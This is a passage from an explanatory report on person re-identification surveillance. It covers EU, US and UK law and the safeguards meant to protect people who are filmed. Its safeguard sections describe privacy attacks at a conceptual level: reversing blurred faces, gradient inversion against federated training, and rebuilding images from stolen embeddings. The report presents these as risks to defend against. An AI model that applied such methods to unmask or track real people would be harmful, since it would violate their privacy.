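Under the postponed rules, suppliers will have to manage risks, test accuracy and design the system so that people can oversee it. Two people must separately confirm an identification before an operator acts on it, although EU or national law may exempt police. That check would be useful for re-ID because its false matches tend to look like the person in the query.

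Police who use such a system on recorded video to look for a particular suspect will also have to seek approval from a judge or an administrative authority, beforehand or within 48 hours. They will not need approval to first identify a possible suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. Until December 2027, searches of recorded video are governed mainly by the Law Enforcement Directive and national law.

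A supplier that accepts the narrow reading will assume that the high-risk duties for remote identification don't apply to its product. But software that filters people by sex or age may still fall under separate high-risk rules on biometric categorisation, even if it identifies nobody. This could make a crude attribute search easier to regulate under the AI Act than a more accurate embedding search, which is the reverse of how the Data Protection Board treats the two under Article 9 of the GDPR.

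### American laws on faces and bodies

The United States has left biometric privacy mostly to states and cities. Illinois has one of the strictest laws, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. It requires a company to get a person's written consent before collecting a biometric identifier and lets people sue for $1,000 over a negligent violation or $5,000 over an intentional or reckless one.

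The Illinois law covers a fixed list of identifiers: retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. It excludes photographs and "physical descriptions such as height, weight, hair color, or eye color". Visitor 418's build and coat are not on the list, and her build is close to the descriptions that the law excludes. How the GDPR treats data depends on what a system uses it for, so it can cover new kinds of measurement more easily than the Illinois law can, although the Illinois law gives companies a clearer idea of what is forbidden.

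A customer could still sue if the store's software used her face along with her body, as Avigilon Appearance Search does. If the store used an ordinary re-ID network, she might argue that her face was visible in the crop and contributed to the embedding. The store would answer that the software never measured the geometry of her face, and a court would have to decide whether processing all the pixels of a crop counts as scanning the face in it.

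The table sets Illinois beside three city laws.

| Law | Whom it binds | What it covers | Does it reach the example? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois (2008) | Private companies | Listed identifiers, including face geometry | No, unless the software scans faces |
| Portland, Oregon (2020) | Businesses open to the public | Face recognition | No |
| San Francisco (2019) | City departments, including police | Ban on face recognition; approval rules for other surveillance technology | The ban, no; the approval rules, yes |
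| New York City (2021) | Shops, restaurants and entertainment venues | Physiological or biological characteristics used to help identify someone | Possibly, through her build |

Portland's law forbids the store to recognise the woman by her face but lets it track her by everything else. San Francisco's ban is also limited to faces. The city separately requires approval for surveillance technology, including software that processes visual or location data that someone could associate with an individual. That definition covers re-ID, although the term does not appear in it. In March 2024, however, San Francisco voters allowed the police to use new technology for a year before submitting a policy for approval.

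New York City's definition also covers characteristics that the law does not list. These arguably include a person's build, though they do not include clothing such as a coat. A shop may use such characteristics as long as it puts up a sign and does not sell or profit from the data. The law exempts photographs and video unless software analyses them to identify people by their bodily characteristics.

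California's consumer privacy law defines biometric information to include gait patterns that contain identifying information, so a large store that recognised the woman by her walk would be more clearly covered than one that recognised her by her coat. The law applies to businesses and not to the police.

Biometric laws therefore mostly don't restrict police when they track people by their bodies. The Illinois law excludes government agencies and their contractors, and the usual limits on police face recognition cover only faces. Veritone's chief executive described Track as a tool for places where police may not track faces. Cities that want to close this gap could copy San Francisco's broader definition of surveillance technology, which does not depend on what counts as biometric.

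### When does following someone become a search?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable government searches. Regardless of state biometrics law, it could require police to get a warrant to follow the woman for a long period, but it doesn't apply to the store.

For decades, the main precedent favoured the police. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court held that someone travelling on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in movements from one place to another, because officers could have watched the same journey from a car. A lawyer for the police would argue that if officers may follow a woman down the street, they may also find her in video from that street.

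The Court treated records covering a longer period differently in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators had obtained 127 days of location records from a suspect's phone company, with about 101 points a day. The Court held that obtaining at least seven days of such records was a search and generally required a warrant. It reasoned that the records gave a detailed picture of a person's life, that they were cheap to obtain, and that police could use them to trace almost anyone's past movements, even if they hadn't suspected that person at the time.

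All of this could apply to a city that keeps its video and makes it searchable by person. The argument, often called the mosaic theory, is that many sightings can reveal more together than any of them does alone. Thirty days of pictures may show where the woman sleeps, worships and sees a doctor, while a single picture of her at a bus stop reveals little.

But the Court also wrote that its decision did not call into question "conventional surveillance techniques and tools, such as security cameras". Phones record nearly everywhere their owners go, while cameras cover only certain places and re-ID misses many sightings. Police could argue that re-ID merely helps them view conventional footage faster. The opposing lawyer could answer that cameras were conventional because nobody could search a month of footage for one stranger in a few minutes.

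In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), a federal appeals court accepted an argument of this kind about aerial video. Planes filmed about 90% of Baltimore for up to 12 hours a day. People appeared only as dots, and the police kept the images for 45 days. The city argued that it could follow a dot only for short periods because the planes did not film at night. The court found, by eight votes to seven, that police could still identify people and trace their movements by combining the tracks with other information, and that accessing the data was a search.

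Like re-ID, the Baltimore system followed people without recognising their faces and produced a record that could be harmful despite its gaps. Re-ID tries to bridge such gaps by recognising the same person on the next camera.

A different appeals court reached the opposite result the same year, in a case less similar to re-ID. In *United States v. Tuggle*, police had aimed three cameras at the area around a suspect's home for about 18 months. The court held that this was not a search, partly because the cameras watched one location and did not reveal all the suspect's movements.

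Under these decisions, following the woman across twenty cameras on one afternoon is probably not a search, but reconstructing a month of her movements across a city might be. The courts have not said how many cameras or days would make it one, and *Carpenter*'s seven days apply only to phone records. It would also be odd for the police to use the system's errors as a defence, because they would have to argue that its record of her movements is too patchy to invade her privacy but good enough to use in an investigation.

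### Search by jacket in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR's definition of biometric data when it left the EU. Its Data Protection Act 2018 requires police to show that processing such data to identify someone is strictly necessary. In the first court case on live face recognition, brought against South Wales Police, the court applied this requirement to everyone the cameras scanned, including passers-by whose data the system deleted straight away. In 2020, the Court of Appeal found the force's use unlawful, partly because its policies left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The reasoning about passers-by could also cover the embeddings of people who walk past a re-ID camera, if those embeddings are biometric data.

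The government has suggested that search by clothing isn't biometric. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) divided the technology into three groups. Biometric tools match faces, fingerprints and DNA. Inferential tools detect behaviour, such as someone repeatedly pacing at a known suicide hotspot. Object recognition identifies items such as hats, bags and vehicles. As an example of object recognition, the consultation described police searching hundreds of hours of CCTV to trace the route of a wanted person in a particular colour and style of jacket.

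That is almost the same as police searching for the green coat. The consultation also said that technology that identifies people by the way they walk is biometric. A re-ID network may combine coat, build and walk in one list of numbers, and nobody can readily tell which numbers describe the coat. The division works for a program that looks for jackets, but a re-ID model falls partly into each group.

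There is a reasonable case for treating object search more lightly. Officers have always looked for a red car or a man in a striped jumper, and requiring special approval each time would slow down ordinary police work. But in the government's example, the jacket is only a means of tracing a person. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, proposed that the new law should depend on what a tool does, covering any tool that police use to identify, match, monitor or profile people. The law would then cover following someone across cameras, whether the software used their face or their clothing.

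The consultation asked whether the law should apply to technology that identifies clothing, belongings or vehicles. It closed in February 2026, having received 1,261 completed online submissions and 588 separate emails, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

The government replied on 4 November in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), promising legislation on "biometrics, facial recognition, and similar technologies" for police and other public bodies, and a new independent oversight body. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published the same day, said the new body would oversee "current and future technologies" and could ask a court to stop a force from using them. Police would need independent tests for bias by age, gender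 or race.

These phrases could include search by clothing, but they do not commit the government to covering it. One of the most specific promises applies only to face recognition, which police could use only when they believed wanted people might be in the area. EconoTimes describes the whole plan as covering "biometric systems". If the bill uses that term and keeps the consultation's groups, police could follow the person in the green coat without meeting the new conditions.

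William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan on 17 November. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he said Parliament must be able to add other technologies later, especially as video analytics will change what ordinary cameras can do. He also asked who would judge whether each technology was acceptable, and how the government would define necessity and proportionality. The framework is to be part of the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet put before Parliament. On 25 November, Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened a wider inquiry into police technology (*New inquiry*, 2026).

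The store would remain under Britain's version of the GDPR, with the Information Commissioner's Office as its regulator. The government also plans a separate code for businesses that use face recognition against crime. Webster wants to know how anyone will enforce it. Because the code is about face recognition, it would also have little relevance to a shop that tracks people by their clothing.

Scotland has its own rules for most policing. The 2020 law that created its biometrics commissioner defines biometric data as information about bodily or behavioural characteristics that can help establish identity "on its own or in combination with other information". That wording suits re-ID better, because a person's build rarely identifies them alone but may do so when combined with a coat, a place and a time. But public cameras in Scotland still operate under a 2011 framework that has not kept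 up with AI analysis and live face recognition, according to Liang (2026), in *Scotland’s biometrics commissioner calls for new public surveillance strategy*.

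## What can protect the people who are filmed?

Blurring, anonymisation and special training methods mainly protect people whose images end up in datasets. People who walk past a working camera system depend mostly on rules that limit what its operator may do.

| Safeguard | Whom it protects | Against whom |
|---|---|---|
| Face blurring | People in published images | Anyone who might recognise their faces |
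| Full-body anonymisation | People in published or shared footage | Recipients who try to match them to other images |
| Synthetic training data | People who would otherwise be in the training images | Developers, and anyone who obtains the dataset |
| Federated training | People in the training images | The other organisations that take part |
| Rules of use | People searched for and everyone passing | The operator and its staff |

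### Blurring faces

In *How important are faces for person re-identification?* (2020), Dietlmeier, Antony and colleagues tested six re-ID models on five datasets, including Market-1501 and footage from the Cleveland airport. They blurred every face that a face detector found, which lowered mAP by an average of 1.4 points. When the models also trained on blurred images, the loss shrank to 0.6 points. The effect was occasionally larger. One model's Rank-1 accuracy on the airport images fell from 60.3% to 51.7%, although retraining on blurred images brought it back to 59.2%.

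Later tests on other datasets gave similar results. Yıldız and Kasım (2024) collected 4.45 million images for *ENTIRe-ID* from 37 public internet cameras on four continents. Blurring the faces lowered mAP by 0.6 to 2.1 points for models trained on other datasets, so faces matter little on unfamiliar cameras either. Sedighi Moghaddam and colleagues also found only a marginal loss. In their tests, a re-ID model did better than a face recognition model even on queries chosen for their clearly visible faces.

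Blurring faces therefore hinders researchers little and makes it harder for strangers to name the people in a published dataset. For the same reason, it offers almost no protection against re-ID, so a station could blur every face it records and still follow passengers between cameras.

Dietlmeier and colleagues considered strong blurring safe because it removes fine detail. Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Blur*, showed that common blurring software leaves enough information for an attacker who knows its settings to reverse it approximately. The attacker looks for the image that would give the published one if blurred in the same way:

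x* = argmin ‖y − G(x)‖

where y is the published image, G the blurring operation and x a candidate original. Coarse pixelation resisted this attack, and a black box leaves nothing to recover. In the tests by Dietlmeier and colleagues, blacking out faces instead of blurring them cost only 0.2 to 0.3 points of mAP, so publishers have little reason to choose blurring.

### Replacing the whole body

Full-body anonymisation replaces each person in a video with an invented one. The aim is to keep the footage useful, for example for training software to recognise actions. Bharadwaj, Danier and colleagues (2026), in *StablePrivacy*, do this as follows:

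1. Software outlines each person and records their pose as a skeleton of joints.
2. The method adds heavy noise to a compressed copy of the frame, which destroys most of the person's appearance.
3. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, removes the noise in stages and draws a new person in the same pose. The method puts the original background back at each stage.
4. A second copy with only light noise guides the drawing, so that the new person has a similar structure and suits the scene.
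5. Stored features from the previous frame stop the new person's appearance from flickering.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used re-ID to measure both privacy and usefulness. For privacy, an ordinary re-ID model searched the original images using anonymised ones as queries, so a high score means that identity leaks. For usefulness, they trained a new model on anonymised images and tested it on real ones. These are the mAP scores on MSMT17 for their method and three alternatives:

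| Method | Leakage (lower is better) | Usefulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Redrawing from pose and background only | 8.5% | 19.7% |
| RAD, which treats each frame separately | 15.5% | 31.2% |
| AnimateDiff, a general video generator | 21.5% | 36.7% |
| StablePrivacy | 20.4% | 40.5% |

More useful images generally leak more. One reason is that the lightly noised copy keeps the type and colour of clothing, which re-ID models rely on. If only one person in the footage wears an orange coat, her replacement may wear one too.

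Anonymisation can leave other identifying traces. StablePrivacy keeps each person's movements, and a gait recognition model still ranked the right person first for 13.0% of anonymised videos, compared with 24.7% of the originals. According to *Low-Latency Video Anonymization for Crowd Anomaly Detection* (2024), bags and umbrellas can reveal who people are even after software has hidden their bodies. Hiding these belongings too reduced a re-ID model's mAP to 0.6%. *Data-Driven but Privacy-Conscious* (2023) found that even a plain white cutout leaves the silhouette and the background as clues.

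Aufschläger, Folz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning*, tried to stop clothing from identifying people by choosing new colours for it at random. When they searched anonymised CUHK03 images using the original photographs, rank-1 accuracy fell from 62.4% to 16.9%. That is still far from anonymity, since a random guess would be right only about once in a thousand tries. Blurring the whole body reduced accuracy further, to 9.4%, but damaged the images much more. Redrawing the people in a street scene took over a minute, so the method suits datasets better than live video.

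These tests assume a weak attacker, whose re-ID model was never trained on anonymised images. *On the Importance of Conditioning for Privacy-Preserving Data Augmentation* (2025) describes a model trained on pairs of original and anonymised images. It picked the right person from a pool of candidates 68% of the time, because anonymisation had preserved many edges in the image. That figure depends on the size of the pool, so it isn't comparable with the scores above, but it shows that an attacker can train a model to identify people in anonymised images.

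A low leakage score may also just mean that the re-ID model is easy to fool. In *Context-Aware Full Body Anonymization using Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), a slight change of colour made one model fail. *MIRAGE* (2026), which describes a privacy system for smart glasses, therefore recommends also testing anonymisation against models trained on the protected images.

None of this limits an operator who keeps the original video. Some methods preserve the operator's ability to search. *PixelFade* (2024) turns people into noise-like images that authorised re-ID models can still match, and *Learnable Privacy-Preserving Anonymization for Pedestrian Images* (2022) describes a reversible disguise with the same purpose. Both could protect passers-by from someone who steals the images, but not from the organisation that filmed them.

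### Training on invented people

Developers can avoid collecting some images of real people by generating images of invented ones. *A Dual-stage Prompt-driven Privacy-preserving Paradigm for Person Re-Identification* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this with written prompts instead of the game engines used for earlier synthetic datasets. ChatGPT supplied lists of clothes, colours, hairstyles, builds and skin tones, which software combined into descriptions. Stable Diffusion then drew each character in several poses on one canvas, and software cut out the figures and pasted them onto generated backgrounds. Nobody had to label the images, because every figure on a canvas shows the same character. The dataset, GenePerson, has 130,519 images of 6,641 invented people.

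The table lists the paper's Rank-1 and mAP scores, in that order, in per cent. PDM is an additional training method meant to separate a person's identity from the style of the image.

| Training images | Test on Market-1501 | Test on DukeMTMC-reID |
|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 (real) | – | 30.7 / 15.0 |
| DukeMTMC-reID (real) | 49.8 / 22.5 | – |
| RandPerson (game engine) | 55.6 / 28.8 | 47.6 / 27.1 |
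| GenePerson | 57.0 / 31.9 | 56.1 / 36.1 |
| GenePerson with PDM | 57.7 / 32.6 | 57.5 / 37.2 |

Real images still seem to prepare a model for new cameras better than GenePerson does, although Li, Liu and colleagues conclude the opposite. Their model starts from CLIP, and its scores with real training data look too low for a model with that advantage. When Sedighi Moghaddam and colleagues trained CLIP-ReID on real images, it reached 65.4% Rank-1 when trained on DukeMTMC-reID and tested on Market-1501, and 69.3% with the datasets swapped. Its mAP in these two tests was 9 and 14 points higher than the best GenePerson results, though the training recipes differ.

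Methods that train on synthetic data still use images of real people. Stable Diffusion and CLIP were trained on huge collections of web images, including photographs of people. Half of the GenePerson tests also used the images of Duke students that the university had withdrawn.

### Training without pooling images

Federated training lets several organisations build a shared model without exchanging images. For example, three airports could each train it on their own footage. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Aware Suppression and Aggregation for Federated DG ReID*, describe one round:

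1. A central server sends the current network to every organisation, known as a client.
2. Each client trains the network on its own labelled images.
3. Each client sends back the trained network but keeps the final classification layer, which has an output for every person in its data.
4. The server averages the networks to produce the next shared version.

Their method, FedSupWA, ran for 60 rounds. It tries to stop each client from pulling the network towards its own cameras. Before training, it compares the client's previous network with the shared one and gives each weight j a coefficient

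vⱼ = 1 − (Δⱼ − Δ_min) / (Δ_max − Δ_min + ε)

where Δⱼ is the size of the difference for that weight and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The client then multiplies each weight's next change by its coefficient. If three weights differ by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the first keeps its whole change, the second keeps half and the third keeps almost none. When averaging, the server is meant to give more influence to clients whose accuracy improves after this step. (As printed, the formula does the opposite, probably because the paper swaps two symbols.)

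The table gives Rank-1, then mAP, in per cent. Each test dataset was new to the model, which had trained on three others.

| Method | Market-1501 | MSMT17 | CUHK03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedPav (2020), ResNet-50 | 49.4 / 25.4 | 15.5 / 5.2 | 24.3 / 22.5 |
| SSCU (2025), ResNet-50 | 66.4 / 39.5 | 32.3 / 11.9 | 34.1 / 32.8 |
| FedSupWA, ResNet-50 | 68.9 / 42.0 | 33.4 / 12.4 | 36.6 / 36.1 |
| FedSupWA, vision transformer | 71.4 / 48.0 | 43.7 / 20.1 | 35.0 / 34.9 |

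Federated training has improved a lot since 2020, but keeping the images separate still seems to reduce accuracy. M3L, a 2020 method that trains on pooled images, reached 48.1% mAP on Market-1501, six points more than the federated method FedSupWA with a ResNet-50, though the two methods' training datasets were not exactly the same.

*FDGReID* (Niu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) goes further by letting clients share information about the style of their images. It reports better results than earlier federated methods and claims "strict data privacy compliance" because the raw images stay with each client. Keeping the images there is not enough to ensure compliance, because data protection law also covers how each client obtained and used them, and what a client shares can reveal something about its images.

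A simple case shows how a model update can leak its training data. Suppose a client trains on one image, and one layer of the network multiplies its inputs x by weights W and adds a number b. The gradients, which determine how training changes W and b, are

∂L/∂W = e · x and ∂L/∂b = e

where e is the layer's error. Anyone who sees both gradients can divide the first by the second and recover x exactly. If the inputs were 2 and 3 and the error was 0.5, the gradients are (1, 1.5) and 0.5, and dividing gives 2 and 3 again. In a deep network, an attacker can instead search for an image that would have produced the same update. Li, Liu and colleagues name this attack, gradient inversion, as a risk of federated training.

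The attack gets harder as an update combines more images. Each FedSupWA client takes 200 training steps between updates, with 64 images per step for the ResNet-50, which should hide individual images much better than a single step would. But Yu and colleagues did not test an attack, so their results show only how accurate the model is.

Embeddings can leak information too. *Assessing Privacy Risks from Feature Vector Reconstruction Attacks* (2022) describes how a thief could turn a stolen face embedding back into an approximate picture, then use face recognition to find the person's name. In *On the Adversarial Inversion of Deep Biometric Representations* (2023), images rebuilt from biometric embeddings under conditions that favoured the attacker matched the right person 52.2% of the time, compared with 0.3% for guessing.

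Neither study is about whole-body re-ID, whose embeddings may contain too little facial detail to rebuild a face. But even without rebuilding a face, a thief who also has the re-ID model could compute an embedding from a photograph of someone, find the closest stolen embeddings and read the times and places stored with them.

Synthetic and federated training protect people in the training data, but not the people operators later use the model on. A passenger tracked through a station gains no privacy from the software having been trained on images of invented people. If these methods make accurate models easier to build, more operators may use such models.

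### Rules for operators

Limits on how long an operator keeps footage are the simplest protection for passers-by, because nobody can search deleted footage. A short limit prevents anyone from reconstructing a month of someone's movements, and a search of three days' footage should produce only about a tenth as many false matches as a search of 30 days'. But police also lose evidence of crimes that victims report late. The limit should also cover embeddings and saved routes, which remain searchable after the operator deletes the video.

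A warrant requirement protects people from unjustified searches by making police persuade a judge first. A weaker rule requires the officer to record a reason, which takes seconds and suits emergencies, but does not on its own limit searches to serious matters. In the Flock Safety logs described earlier, police gave loitering as their reason.

Encryption could enforce an approval rule. In *MIRAGE*, the glasses encrypt the original images of bystanders, and a trusted third party releases a key only after authorisation. Each key covers one person's images over a limited period. A city could give a court or regulator that role for its street cameras. This would work only if the keyholder were independent of the police and the system did not store searchable embeddings before encrypting the images.

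Audit logs let someone check searches afterwards. A useful log would record who searched, the query image, the cameras and dates, the similarity threshold, the results and what police did next. The Flock logs revealed the loitering searches because someone outside the police examined them. An independent reviewer need not read every entry. If 2% of searches are improper, a random sample of 100 will include at least one with a probability of

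1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

provided the reviewer can recognise it. Without such checks, a breach can go unnoticed for years, as it did at Duke.

Some uses may be too harmful to allow even with a warrant, such as identifying everyone at a peaceful protest. A ban protects people only if it covers the software police use. If it covers only face recognition, police can still use Track. A ban on following people across cameras by any technique would be harder to avoid.

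These cases show how rules can fail and how abuses are discovered, but they don't measure how much any rule reduces misuse. Researchers could measure the number of searches, and the share made for minor offences, before and after a city introduces a rule, and compare the change with that in similar cities without the rule.

Finally, operators could publish error tests from their own cameras. Local tests matter because, as Huaman and colleagues found, a model's score on its own training dataset hardly predicts its results on real street footage. An operator could ask volunteers to walk past its cameras on different days, search for them at the usual threshold, and count how many the system finds and how many strangers it wrongly matches.

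Confirming a low false-match rate takes many comparisons. If a test produces no false matches in n independent comparisons, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% therefore takes at least 30,000 comparisons without an error. The larger Video LINCS test had 66 volunteers, who make only 2,145 pairs of different people, and those pairs are not fully independent. The operator would also need enough comparisons for each group of people it reports on separately.
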